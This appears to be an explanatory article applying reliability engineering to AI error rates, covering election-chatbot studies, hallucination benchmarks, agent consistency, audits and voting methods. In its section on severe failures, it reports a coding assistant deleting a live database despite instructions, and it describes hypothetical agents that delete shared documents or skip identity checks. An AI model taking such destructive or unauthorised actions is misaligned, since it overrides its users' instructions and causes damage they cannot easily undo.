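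Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar.

The June test by de la Fuente and colleagues gives some support to the ranking. In that test, 11% of answers from GPT-5.5 and 36% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to be accurate, current and complete. The confirmation isn't fully independent, because this test also used developer interfaces for every model except Meta's. With 150 English answers per model, chance could move a rate near 36% by about eight percentage points either way. The differences among the four weakest models, which failed 34% to 39% of the time, could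 therefore be due to chance, but their gap from GPT-5.5 is much too large for that.

The June rates probably overstate errors for the country as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which is where a model is most likely to be out of date. In Spanish, 55% of the answers were accurate, current and complete, compared with 71% in English.

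The highest rates come from the study by the company Forum AI that Bloomberg reported in May. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. According to Anchor Change, a newsletter written by one of Forum AI's experts, experts judged over 12,500 answers. Of the election answers, 36% had a factual error and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer that failed any one of the three counted as a failure, so the 90% isn't a rate of false answers.

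The rates for factual errors alone differ by a factor of seven, from 5.1% of answers in Gardner's study to 36% in Forum AI's. The studies were five months apart and used different chatbots, questions and graders. Nobody has had both teams grade the same answers, which would show how much of the gap comes from the graders.

### The Omniscience benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models. One of the best-known for factual errors is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It publishes a "hallucination rate" that readers often mistake for the share of answers that are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the definition:

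hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator of the hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 67 right and 24 wrong, and declines the other 9. Its hallucination rate is 24/(24 + 9), or 73%, although it gave wrong answers to 24% of all questions and 26% of those it attempted.

The hallucination rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. That is useful, but it isn't a defect rate, and it can rise even as a model makes fewer errors. A model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong and 2 declined would have a hallucination rate of 80%, though it makes a third as many errors as the first model.

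The benchmark's main score, the net score, is easier to interpret. It adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, and it ranges from −100 to 100. Accuracy minus the net score is therefore the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and an accuracy of 79%, so it was wrong on about 12% of all questions. Its hallucination rate works out at about 57%.

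Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score is below 64, because all the scores from 64 up are for Fable 5.2 at various settings. Carbon can therefore have answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly. It was wrong on between 1% and 4% of all questions and must have declined, or only partly answered, at least a third.

Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Fable 5.2, with 79 right and 12 wrong in every 100, therefore scores 67, and an imaginary cautious model with 60 right and 2 wrong scores 58. If each wrong answer cancelled three right ones, the cautious model would lead by 54 to 43. The two would tie if each wrong answer cancelled 1.9 right ones.

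A low hallucination rate alone proves little, because a model can achieve it by hardly answering anything. According to Artificial Analysis, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, at 8%, and another tiny model had the lowest rate on the previous version, at 1%.

Scores have risen fast. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Comparing that 13 with today's 67 understates the progress, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, which lowered most scores.

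The next table lists the answer-level rates and the extraction result. Each rate applies only to its own set of questions and is not a general error rate for AI.

| What people tested | What counted as a defect | Rate | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small models extracting fields from recall notices | At least one of four reviewers rated the value below fully correct | 3.3% of values | 180 values from 30 notices (Megahed and colleagues) |
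| Seven AI services, all election questions | Clear factual error | 5.1% of answers | October 2026 sample (Gardner) |
| Seven AI services, questions about how to vote | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% of answers | October 2026 sample (Gardner) |
| Six models, questions about how to vote | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% of answers | 900 English answers, June 2026 (de la Fuente and colleagues) |
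| Four chatbots, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% of answers | Part of a study of over 12,500 answers, reported in May 2026 (Bloomberg) |
| Claude Fable 5.2, hard factual questions | Incorrect answer, not counting refusals | About 12% of questions | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (Artificial Analysis) |

### Why some error is to be expected

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to the two stages of a model's training. In the first, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns it can learn. Others, such as a stranger's birthday, follow none, so the model has to guess unless it saw the fact in training.

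We can estimate how many facts a model has never seen from the number that appear exactly once in its training text. If someone catches 100 butterflies and 20 are the only specimen of their species, the next catch has about a one in five chance of being a new species. By similar reasoning, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

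Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general result that compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors, and the model has to sort them. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. Then:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements and *E* the number of plausible false ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so *V*/*E* is about 0.3%. δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the text it learned from, and it should be small after the first stage of training. A model that misjudges 10% of birthday statements would therefore get nearly 20% wrong when it writes its own.

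In the second stage, developers adjust the model to be more useful, which could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks prevent this by giving one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

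This doesn't make errors inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replies "I don't know" never errs. Their bound applies to a model that faithfully imitates its training text, but a finished product can decline to answer where the bound predicts a mistake. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% hallucination rate suggests that developers can prevent many errors this way, though it leaves many questions unanswered.

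*Innovation* (2026) raises a more technical problem with Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, the source of the argument about facts seen once. The framework has no notion of truth and treats anything that the source of the training text could contain as a "fact", so a model trained only on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by separating valid statements from errors directly and assuming that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates as a result.

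The argument about rare facts also leaves much of the voting data unexplained. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 20% of the English answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on past election cycles. The dates of the 2024 election aren't rare facts, since they probably appeared thousands of times in the model's training text, and the model could search the web for the new dates. The argument better suits questions that a model answers from memory, such as birthdays, than questions whose answers have changed.

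The claim about scoring is easier to test, since benchmark designers can change the incentive. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't be enough while the main tests reward guessing. According to Raschka, a writer on machine learning, AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's main ranking of models, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. If the second part is one minus the hallucination rate, a model that knows 67% of the answers and declines the rest would gain from guessing only where it had more than a 60% chance of being right. Under ordinary scoring, it would gain from guessing wherever it had any chance of being right. So this benchmark now discourages guessing when the model is unsure, but it is a small part of the ranking.

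### Errors in the answer keys and the graders

A test can't measure an error rate much lower than that of its answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, and a model gives wrong answers to 5 of the others. If the model answers the 20 correctly, the test marks it wrong on all 25, so its measured error rate is 2.5% instead of 0.5%. A second model with twice as many real errors would have a measured rate of 3.0%, only a fifth higher. A model that had learned the key's mistakes would have a lower measured rate than either.

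Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and found enough errors in the answer keys to hide the remaining failures of strong models. After they removed faulty and ambiguous questions, leading models of the time still got some elementary-school arithmetic problems wrong. On the original benchmarks, a developer could have dismissed those failures as errors in the answer key.

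Designers are still correcting their tests. Artificial Analysis lists Terminal-Bench 4.1, a test of computer work, as having the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated programs for checking the results. It also lists a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which originally had 2,500. In a test of legal work, a document with a serious hallucination now gets no credit, even if it meets every grading criterion.

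According to Artificial Analysis, an AI agent wrote the AA-Omniscience questions from authoritative sources. If 1% of the answers in the key were wrong, that would matter little for a model that errs on 12% of the questions, but it could account for a quarter or more of Gemini 4 Carbon's errors. The company keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the average net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points. That is good evidence that models haven't just memorised the public questions, but mistakes in the key would affect both sets, so the comparison can't detect them.

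Grading errors also limit how low a rate can be measured. For the leading questions about elections, de la Fuente and colleagues had an AI model classify the answers. Analysts then checked a 5% sample, which would be about 30 of the 600 answers, and estimated the grader's accuracy at 92% to 100%. Each model answered only 50 of these questions in English, so the highest rate of endorsing a false claim, 4%, was two answers. A grader that is wrong up to 8% of the time can't establish a rate that low. Some of its mistakes wouldn't affect that rate, however, because several of the categories differ only in whether the answer also pointed the reader to a reliable source.

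People aren't a perfect reference either. Megahed and colleagues' four reviewers disagreed on 3.3% of the extracted values, even though the researchers had picked fields that anyone could check against a short text. By the rule of three, a team that wanted to show fewer than 100 defects per million fields would need about 30,000 fields without a failure. At a 3.3% disagreement rate, its reviewers would have to settle about 1,000 disputed cases, and getting more than a few wrong would determine the result.

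## Why AI error rates do not hold steady as a controlled process does

A capability index such as Cpk can forecast a defect rate only if the measured quantity has specification limits and the process is stable. The yield formulas also assume that defects occur at random. Language models meet these conditions poorly, so even a careful measurement of their error rate one month may not predict the next month's rate.

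### Right or wrong, with nothing in between

An inspector who measures a shaft at 0.2514 inches can pass it, see that it is close to the upper limit of 0.2515, and adjust the machine. When a chatbot gives the right closing time for a polling station, the answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving a wrong one.

A tester can only count an AI's wrong answers, so a small sample shows little about the error rate. If 50 answers are all correct, the tester can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 6%. By contrast, measuring 50 shafts can show that the defect rate is below 0.1% if the measurements follow a normal curve.

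Some properties of an AI tool can be measured on a scale. A company that promises replies within ten seconds can measure response times and calculate a capability index from them, but the index would only predict how often replies are late, not how often they are false.

### Failures that return on the same inputs

Chance largely determines which shafts the machine spoils, whereas a language model's failures depend much more on the input. A model that relies on the last election's deadline will mislead everyone who asks about the current one. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital where a model leaves information out of its summaries whenever a patient's notes exceed a certain length.

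Chance also plays some part, because a model can answer the same question differently from one time to the next. Setting it to always choose the most likely next word doesn't fully remove this variation, because rounding in the arithmetic varies slightly with how busy the servers are.

Accuracy, the share of tasks a tool completes correctly, doesn't separate these two patterns. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a second measure that does. They run each task several times and calculate:

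outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the tool completes a given task. A task scores 1 if the tool always or never completes it, and 0 if the tool completes it half the time.

Suppose two tools are both 80% accurate. A predictable tool always fails the same fifth of tasks, so *p*, its chance of success on a given task, is always 1 or 0, and its score is 1. An erratic tool has a *p* of 0.8 on every task, so its score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

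| | Predictable tool | Erratic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% of tasks | 80% of tasks |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Chance that two runs of the same task end differently | 0% | 32% |
| Chance of at least one success in three attempts at a task | 80% | 99.2% |

A predictable tool suits routine work in which people can learn where it fails. If it reads every typed invoice correctly and no handwritten one, a clerk can take the handwritten ones. Running the tool on those again would not help. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that extra attempts reduce random variation but can leave a shared systematic error unchanged.

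A tool that fails unpredictably suits work in which a quick test shows whether an attempt succeeded, such as writing a short program. It is a poor choice for deciding refunds, because two customers with identical claims could get opposite decisions. Rabanser and colleagues consider predictable failures far more manageable, but that is true only if somebody can recognise in advance the fifth of requests that the predictable tool gets wrong. A customer whose request always falls in that fifth would be better off with the unpredictable tool.

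Real agents are between the two. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web and working with files, lists an agent with 79.2% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.84. With five runs per question, a purely erratic agent of that accuracy would get the same result every time on some questions by luck, so it would score about 0.47, not 0.34. The score of 0.84 is about 70% of the way from 0.47 to 1. Most of this agent's failures therefore depended on the question, though chance still mattered.

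### What the Princeton study measured

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on GAIA's 165 questions and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, such as changing a booking for a simulated customer. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.

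Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations, made a fifth of the tool calls fail, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety from the results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks.

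| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of tasks completed correctly) | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy with reworded instructions, as a share of normal accuracy | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy with failing tools, as a share of normal accuracy | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Calibration (1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate) | 0.36 | 0.93 |
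| Chance that a success had a higher confidence rating than a failure | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Overall reliability (leaves out safety) | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Most agents coped with broken tools, but rewording a request often lowered their accuracy more. The most accurate agent kept about 90% of its accuracy when requests were reworded (a score of 0.90). Its accuracy would therefore fall from 80% to about 72%, and its failures would rise from 20 to about 28 per hundred tasks, even though the model and the work were unchanged.

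The confidence ratings might have supplied the missing measurement of how close an answer is to failing. Calibration has improved considerably in recent models, so the best ones now estimate their average chance of success fairly well, but they are much worse at predicting which tasks they will fail. For a randomly chosen success and failure by the most accurate agent, the success had the higher rating only 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

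The study's main finding is that reliability improved far less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. The raw scores exaggerate the gap somewhat, because even the least accurate agent scored 0.69 for overall reliability, which left less room to improve. The most accurate agent scored 0.85, closing 52% of the distance from 0.69 to a perfect score. Accuracy closed 76% of its distance between the same two agents.

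Outcome consistency also depends partly on accuracy. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 because it failed most tasks every time. If an erratic tool improved from 20% to 50% accuracy, its score would fall from 0.36 to 0, but if it improved from 80% to 95%, its score would rise to 0.81. A flat trend in consistency is therefore weaker evidence of stagnation than it looks. The results on rewording and confidence are open to fewer objections.

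Articles about the study's first version quote consistency scores of 30% to 75%. These scores are too low because the original formula gave zero to any task with mixed results, a mistake that readers spotted.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, an article about that first version, that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. That is between one failure in 1,000 tasks and one in 100,000, whereas the most accurate agent failed one in five. They concede that extending the trend in a straight line would bring perfect reliability in three years, but they expect slower progress because they think each tenfold cut in failures will be as hard as the one before. Stronger models have appeared since May 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current agents.

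### The mix of requests

A model's overall error rate is an average over whatever people ask it to do. For example, a software team's agents might succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks, which involve watching a program run, and at 25% of coding tasks.

If the team gives the agents 80 monitoring tasks and 20 coding tasks, it can expect about 31 failures. If it reverses the proportions, it can expect about 64 from the same agents.

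A change in the mix of tasks can also hide an improvement. Suppose a new version succeeds at 85% of monitoring tasks and 40% of coding tasks, and the team now gives it 40 monitoring tasks and 60 coding tasks. Failures rise from 31 to 42 per hundred tasks, although the agents have improved at both kinds of work. This probably happens often, because people tend to hand over harder tasks as their tools get better.

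A benchmark's failure rate also depends on its mix of tasks. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model failed 37.2% of GAIA questions and 20.5% of the airline tasks. Its combined failure rate of 28.9% per task applies only to someone who splits their work evenly between the two.

A buyer can get a better forecast by measuring the error rate for each kind of request and weighting each rate by that kind's expected share of requests. Reliability engineers call these shares an operational profile. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents don't have an operational profile, because people can ask them for anything, and that the classical definition of reliability therefore doesn't apply to them. The argument is strong for a general assistant and much weaker for a tool that only extracts three fields from recall notices.

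### New models and old records

A cutting tool wears, and engineers can plan for the wear. Kellogg and colleagues point out that a language model does not inevitably get worse in this way, because its developers did not train it for one task in one population. But its error rate can change if the supplier replaces the model, and a model without access to current information will give more wrong answers as laws and prices change.

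When a new model replaces an old one, the old error record can become useless within months. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives a failure rate of 39.7% on the airline tasks for that model, released in December 2025. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 20.5% for the model released in April 2026. A company that used the old rate to forecast the new model's failures would have predicted nearly twice as many as occurred. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83.

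Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, conclude that when the model, its tools or the documents it searches change, earlier reliability evidence no longer holds and engineers must retest the affected parts. For example, the extraction app built by Megahed and colleagues ran on one OpenAI model at launch and on a newer, cheaper one for the evaluation, a switch that took one change in the code. The reviewers' ratings are therefore not evidence of how well the launch version worked. Customers may not know about such a switch because, as Kellogg and colleagues note, suppliers don't always announce changes.

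Frequent model replacement also limits how low an error rate anyone can establish. GPT-5.5 followed GPT-5.2 after 133 days. A team that checked 500 answers a day throughout would have about 66,500 answers. Even if it found no errors, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 45 per million answers. At that pace, showing a rate below 3.4 per million would take nearly five years with the same model, without an error.

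### A control chart for daily audits

A team can still detect a change quickly. Shewhart's control limits, set three standard deviations either side of the usual rate, work for AI answers as they did for telephone parts. Suppose a company checks 500 randomly chosen answers a day and usually finds that 2% are wrong. The standard deviation of the daily rate is √(0.02 × 0.98/500), or 0.63 percentage points, so the limits are about 0.1% and 3.9%. A day with 20 or more wrong answers, or with none, falls outside them.

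If the true error rate stays at 2%, the chart gives a false alarm about once every 320 days. The next table shows how long the chart takes to detect a lasting rise.

| New error rate per answer | Chance of an alarm each day | Average days until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12% | 8 |
| 3.5% | 30% | 3.3 |
| 4% | 53% | 1.9 |
| 5% | 87% | 1.1 |

A rise in the error rate from 2% to 3.5% usually goes unnoticed for some days, and has a one-in-six chance of still being unnoticed after five. If the tool gives 10,000 answers a day, it makes 150 extra errors on each of those days.

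The central trade-off in monitoring, according to *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), is that a more sensitive alarm detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Moving the upper limit to two standard deviations would raise the daily chance of detecting the 3.5% rate from 30% to 58%, but a false alarm would come about every 39 days. Checking more answers avoids the trade-off but takes more work. With about 1,900 checked a day and the usual limits, the company would have a 90% chance of detecting the rise on the first day.

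An alarm doesn't show whether the model or the mix of questions has changed. Suppose the tool is wrong on 1% of routine questions and 6% of difficult ones. If a fifth of the questions are difficult, the error rate is the usual 2%. If half of one day's questions are difficult, the expected error rate rises to 3.5%, although the model hasn't changed. Separate charts for the two kinds of question would prevent that confusion, but with only about 100 difficult questions a day, the upper limit on their chart would be an error rate of about 13%.

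Kellogg and colleagues recommend combining groups instead. In their imagined hospital, a model writes three kinds of summary, and each kind shows only an occasional omission. Because all three depend on the same ability to summarise, the hospital sees the pattern only when it combines them. The two approaches are compatible if the groups follow likely causes of error. For example, a hospital could combine different kinds of summary and still separate long inputs from short ones.

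The chart is also reliable only if the grading stays the same. If the supplier of an AI grader updates it, the chart may show a jump that the tool did not cause. At a 2% error rate, a day with no errors has a chance of about 1 in 24,000, so it more likely means that the grader has stopped working.

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes a way to detect changes in a model's answers without a grader. The company records the distribution of the model's answers at the start and measures how far later answers have moved from it, or from the previous period. Comparing with the previous period can miss a slow drift, while comparing with the start also picks up harmless changes in wording. Somebody still has to look at the answers to find out whether they have become worse.

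Xie adds that after a real change, a company should suspend its old guarantees and rebuild them from new data. Meanwhile, it might send answers to human reviewers or switch off the affected feature. The monitoring needed to detect such changes still seems to be rare. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations have reliable ways to assess the quality of AI output in daily use beyond response times and basic error rates, which in software usually count failed requests, not false answers.

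### Most failures are harmless and a few are grave

A control chart counts every wrong answer equally. Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary file-management agents that are both 80% accurate but that no company would treat as equivalent. When the first fails, it misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place, and someone corrects it in seconds. The second has twice permanently deleted shared documents and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct.

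Agents can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way. In another example from Pan and colleagues, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. The caller happens to be the real customer, so a count of wrong outcomes would miss a weakness that an impostor could exploit. They want the definition of failure to include unauthorised actions and breaches of policy.

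Rabanser and colleagues account for severity by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches. A mild breach counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. By this measure, GPT-5.5 was no safer than GPT-5.2 on the airline tasks. It failed only about half as many tasks as GPT-5.2 but broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, against 5.1% for the older model. With only 26 tasks, that difference could easily be chance. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach across all the models.

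These weights are too close together to reflect serious harm, since a severe breach counts only four times as much as a mild one. The FAA's limits for aircraft systems fall by a factor of 100 with each step in severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Suppose a tool gives 10,000 answers a day and 2% are wrong, which makes 200 errors. One error in a thousand is serious and costs $10,000, and the others cost $1 each to fix. The company loses about $2,200 a day, including $2,000 from serious errors, which happen once every five days on average. An update then halves the error rate to 1%, but one error in 250 is now serious. The control chart shows a clear improvement, while the average daily loss rises to about $4,100.

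The audit would take months to reveal the problem, because inspectors checking 500 answers a day would find a grave error about once every 100 days before the update and once every 50 days after it. To know its rate of grave errors, a company has to look for them among all its answers, for instance by logging every refund and deletion.

Outsiders have even less information. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. To calculate a rate from such incidents, an analyst would need to know how many tasks the assistant had carried out without one. Pan and colleagues note that companies rarely record such figures, and would like them to publish the number of tasks, hours of work or tool calls along with each incident.

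## Long chains of AI steps, and voting to remove errors

An agent may need hundreds of steps to finish a task, and one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If each step goes wrong independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *m* steps without an error is (1 − *p*)^*m*. A factory's rolled throughput yield is calculated in the same way, by multiplying the success rates of its steps.

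*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets 99% of steps right. It completes 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. A 1% error rate would be excellent for single questions, but a 1,000-step task is almost certain to fail unless something corrects the errors along the way.

### Whether the error rate per step is constant

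The rule assumes that every step is equally risky and that a single error ruins the task. Real agents can do better or worse than it predicts. An agent that runs a test, sees it fail and corrects its program has made an error without failing the task. But Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, point out that later steps are riskier because a model's output becomes less reliable as the record of its earlier steps grows.

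METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has collected data that can test the assumption. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to agents. It then estimates how long a task (in human working time) can be before an agent's success rate falls to 50%, and how long before it falls to 80%. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that METR's results are roughly what we would expect if an agent had a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human working time. Success would then decline like a radioactive substance, with a half-life *h* equal to the 50% length:

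success rate = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Under this rule, the 80% length should be 0.32 times the 50% length, and the 99% length should be about 1/70 of the 50% length. The table compares these predictions with METR's 2025 estimates for three models from that year.

| Model | Task length at 50% success | Predicted length at 80% success | METR's estimate at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
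| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 52 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

Newer models manage longer tasks, so these figures are useful only for checking the shape of the curve. The half-life rule works fairly well for the first model and badly for the third. But METR's 50% estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours. At the bottom of that interval, the rule would predict 35 minutes, which isn't far from 27 minutes.

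All three models did worse on short tasks than the rule predicts from their 50% length. One likely reason is that some tasks are hard for an agent whatever their length. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 0.1% per step on half of its tasks and 1.9% on the other half, for an average of 1%. It would complete 53% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the rate were 1% on every task, and 30% of 500-step tasks, compared with 0.7%. Nearly all of its successes at 500 steps would come from the easier half. This agrees with the Princeton results, in which most of an agent's failures depended on the question.

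The multiplication rule therefore works fairly well for a chain of similar steps but poorly for a mixed collection of tasks. Applying the average error rate to every task makes long tasks look less likely to succeed than they are.

### Majority votes, and leading by *k*

One way to lower the error rate per step is to run each step several times and take the most common answer. If each of *n* votes (an odd number) is wrong with probability *p*, and the votes are independent, the chance that more than half are wrong is:

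P(majority wrong) = the sum, for *j* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* votes are wrong. With five votes and a 5% error rate, the majority is wrong only if at least three votes are wrong, which happens 0.116% of the time. Five cheap models with 5% errors would be wrong less often than one better model with 1% errors. The formula is slightly pessimistic in one respect, because it counts any three wrong votes as a wrong result. If the three wrong votes gave three different answers, the two right ones would still win.

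A more economical method is to keep asking until one answer is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If only one wrong answer is competing with the right one, the chance that the wrong one wins is:

P(wrong answer wins) = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

This formula comes from the theory of gambling. For every sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the right answer wins. The swapped sequence has *k* more right votes and *k* fewer wrong ones, so it is more likely by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*.

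With a 1% error rate and a required lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in a million steps. Most steps end after three identical votes, so the average is 3.06 votes per step. A fixed vote of five would use more votes and be wrong about ten times in a million. The lead rule does better because it adds votes only when the first few disagree.

Both formulas need *p* to be below 50%. If a model gets a particular step wrong 60% of the time and the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of three votes selects the wrong answer 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of eight selects it 96% of the time.

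### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the lead rule on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Reasoning models that attempted the whole puzzle in one go had managed five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but failed almost every time with more.

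The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that got about one move in a thousand wrong. Without correction, it would have made about a thousand errors over the puzzle's 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, gave each move to fresh copies of the model, collected at least three answers, and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It made every move correctly.

At an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect run with a lead of two and a 99.9% chance with a lead of three, which is why a lead of three was enough. The next table gives the smallest lead needed for at least a 95% chance of a perfect run at other error rates.

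| Error rate per vote | Lead needed | Average votes per move | Votes for the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 million |
| 1% | 4 | 4.1 | 4.3 million |
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 10.5 million |
| 20% | 13 | 22 | 23 million |

The lead needed grows very slowly with the length of the task. At a 0.1% error rate, a puzzle a thousand times as long would need a lead of four. However, the computation needed grows quickly if the votes are too far apart. At that error rate, a copy that made 10,000 moves before each vote would get all of them right only once in about 22,000 attempts. Meyerson and colleagues therefore split the work into single moves.

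The result is also one of the few direct measurements of a very low AI error rate. The run had no errors in a million moves, which by the rule of three puts the error rate after voting below about 2.9 per million moves. That is lower than Six Sigma's 3.4 per million, but it comes from one run on one puzzle.

Several features of the task made this possible. The prompt contained the winning strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. Each step therefore had exactly one right answer, so the program could count votes by matching identical answers. Each copy of the model received only the previous move and the current position, so it did not have to keep track of a long record. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks, as the multiplication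 rule requires.

MAKER also discarded suspect answers instead of counting them in the vote. The model's error rate rose sharply, to around 10%, when an answer exceeded about 700 tokens (word fragments), apparently because the reasoning had become confused and contradictory. The system therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and queried the model again. An earlier version had tried to repair badly formatted answers, which kept more of the confused ones.

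Few office tasks have all these features. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract can't supply a rule that determines each sentence, and two good summaries won't match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only carrying out a plan, not devising one. A small follow-up included some planning. Copies of the model voted on how to split up multiplication problems as well as on the answers, and the system got every five-digit problem right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Ordinary software can do both the puzzle and the multiplication perfectly, so the results are of interest for the method they test.

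Even under these favourable conditions, errors were not independent. Before the main run, the researchers had the model attempt the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and it got none wrong both times. This was encouraging but weak evidence, because by the rule of three it is compatible with repeated errors on up to 0.03% of moves, or about 300 moves in the full puzzle. If errors had been independent in the main run, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two moves. The number was much higher when the researchers counted long or repaired answers as votes, and the strict rules reduced it.

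Move 10,241 was the worst, needing 18 votes when nearly all the others needed three to five. The third peg held eleven disks, which the prompt listed from the bottom up, starting with disk 14 and ending with disk 2. Some copies of the model misread disk 14 as the top disk and concluded that disk 13 could go there. The right answer eventually won, and extra votes collected afterwards widened its lead. But if the model had made this mistake slightly more often than not, voting would have selected the wrong move, and one such error is enough to make a million-move task fail.

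### The Six Sigma Agent

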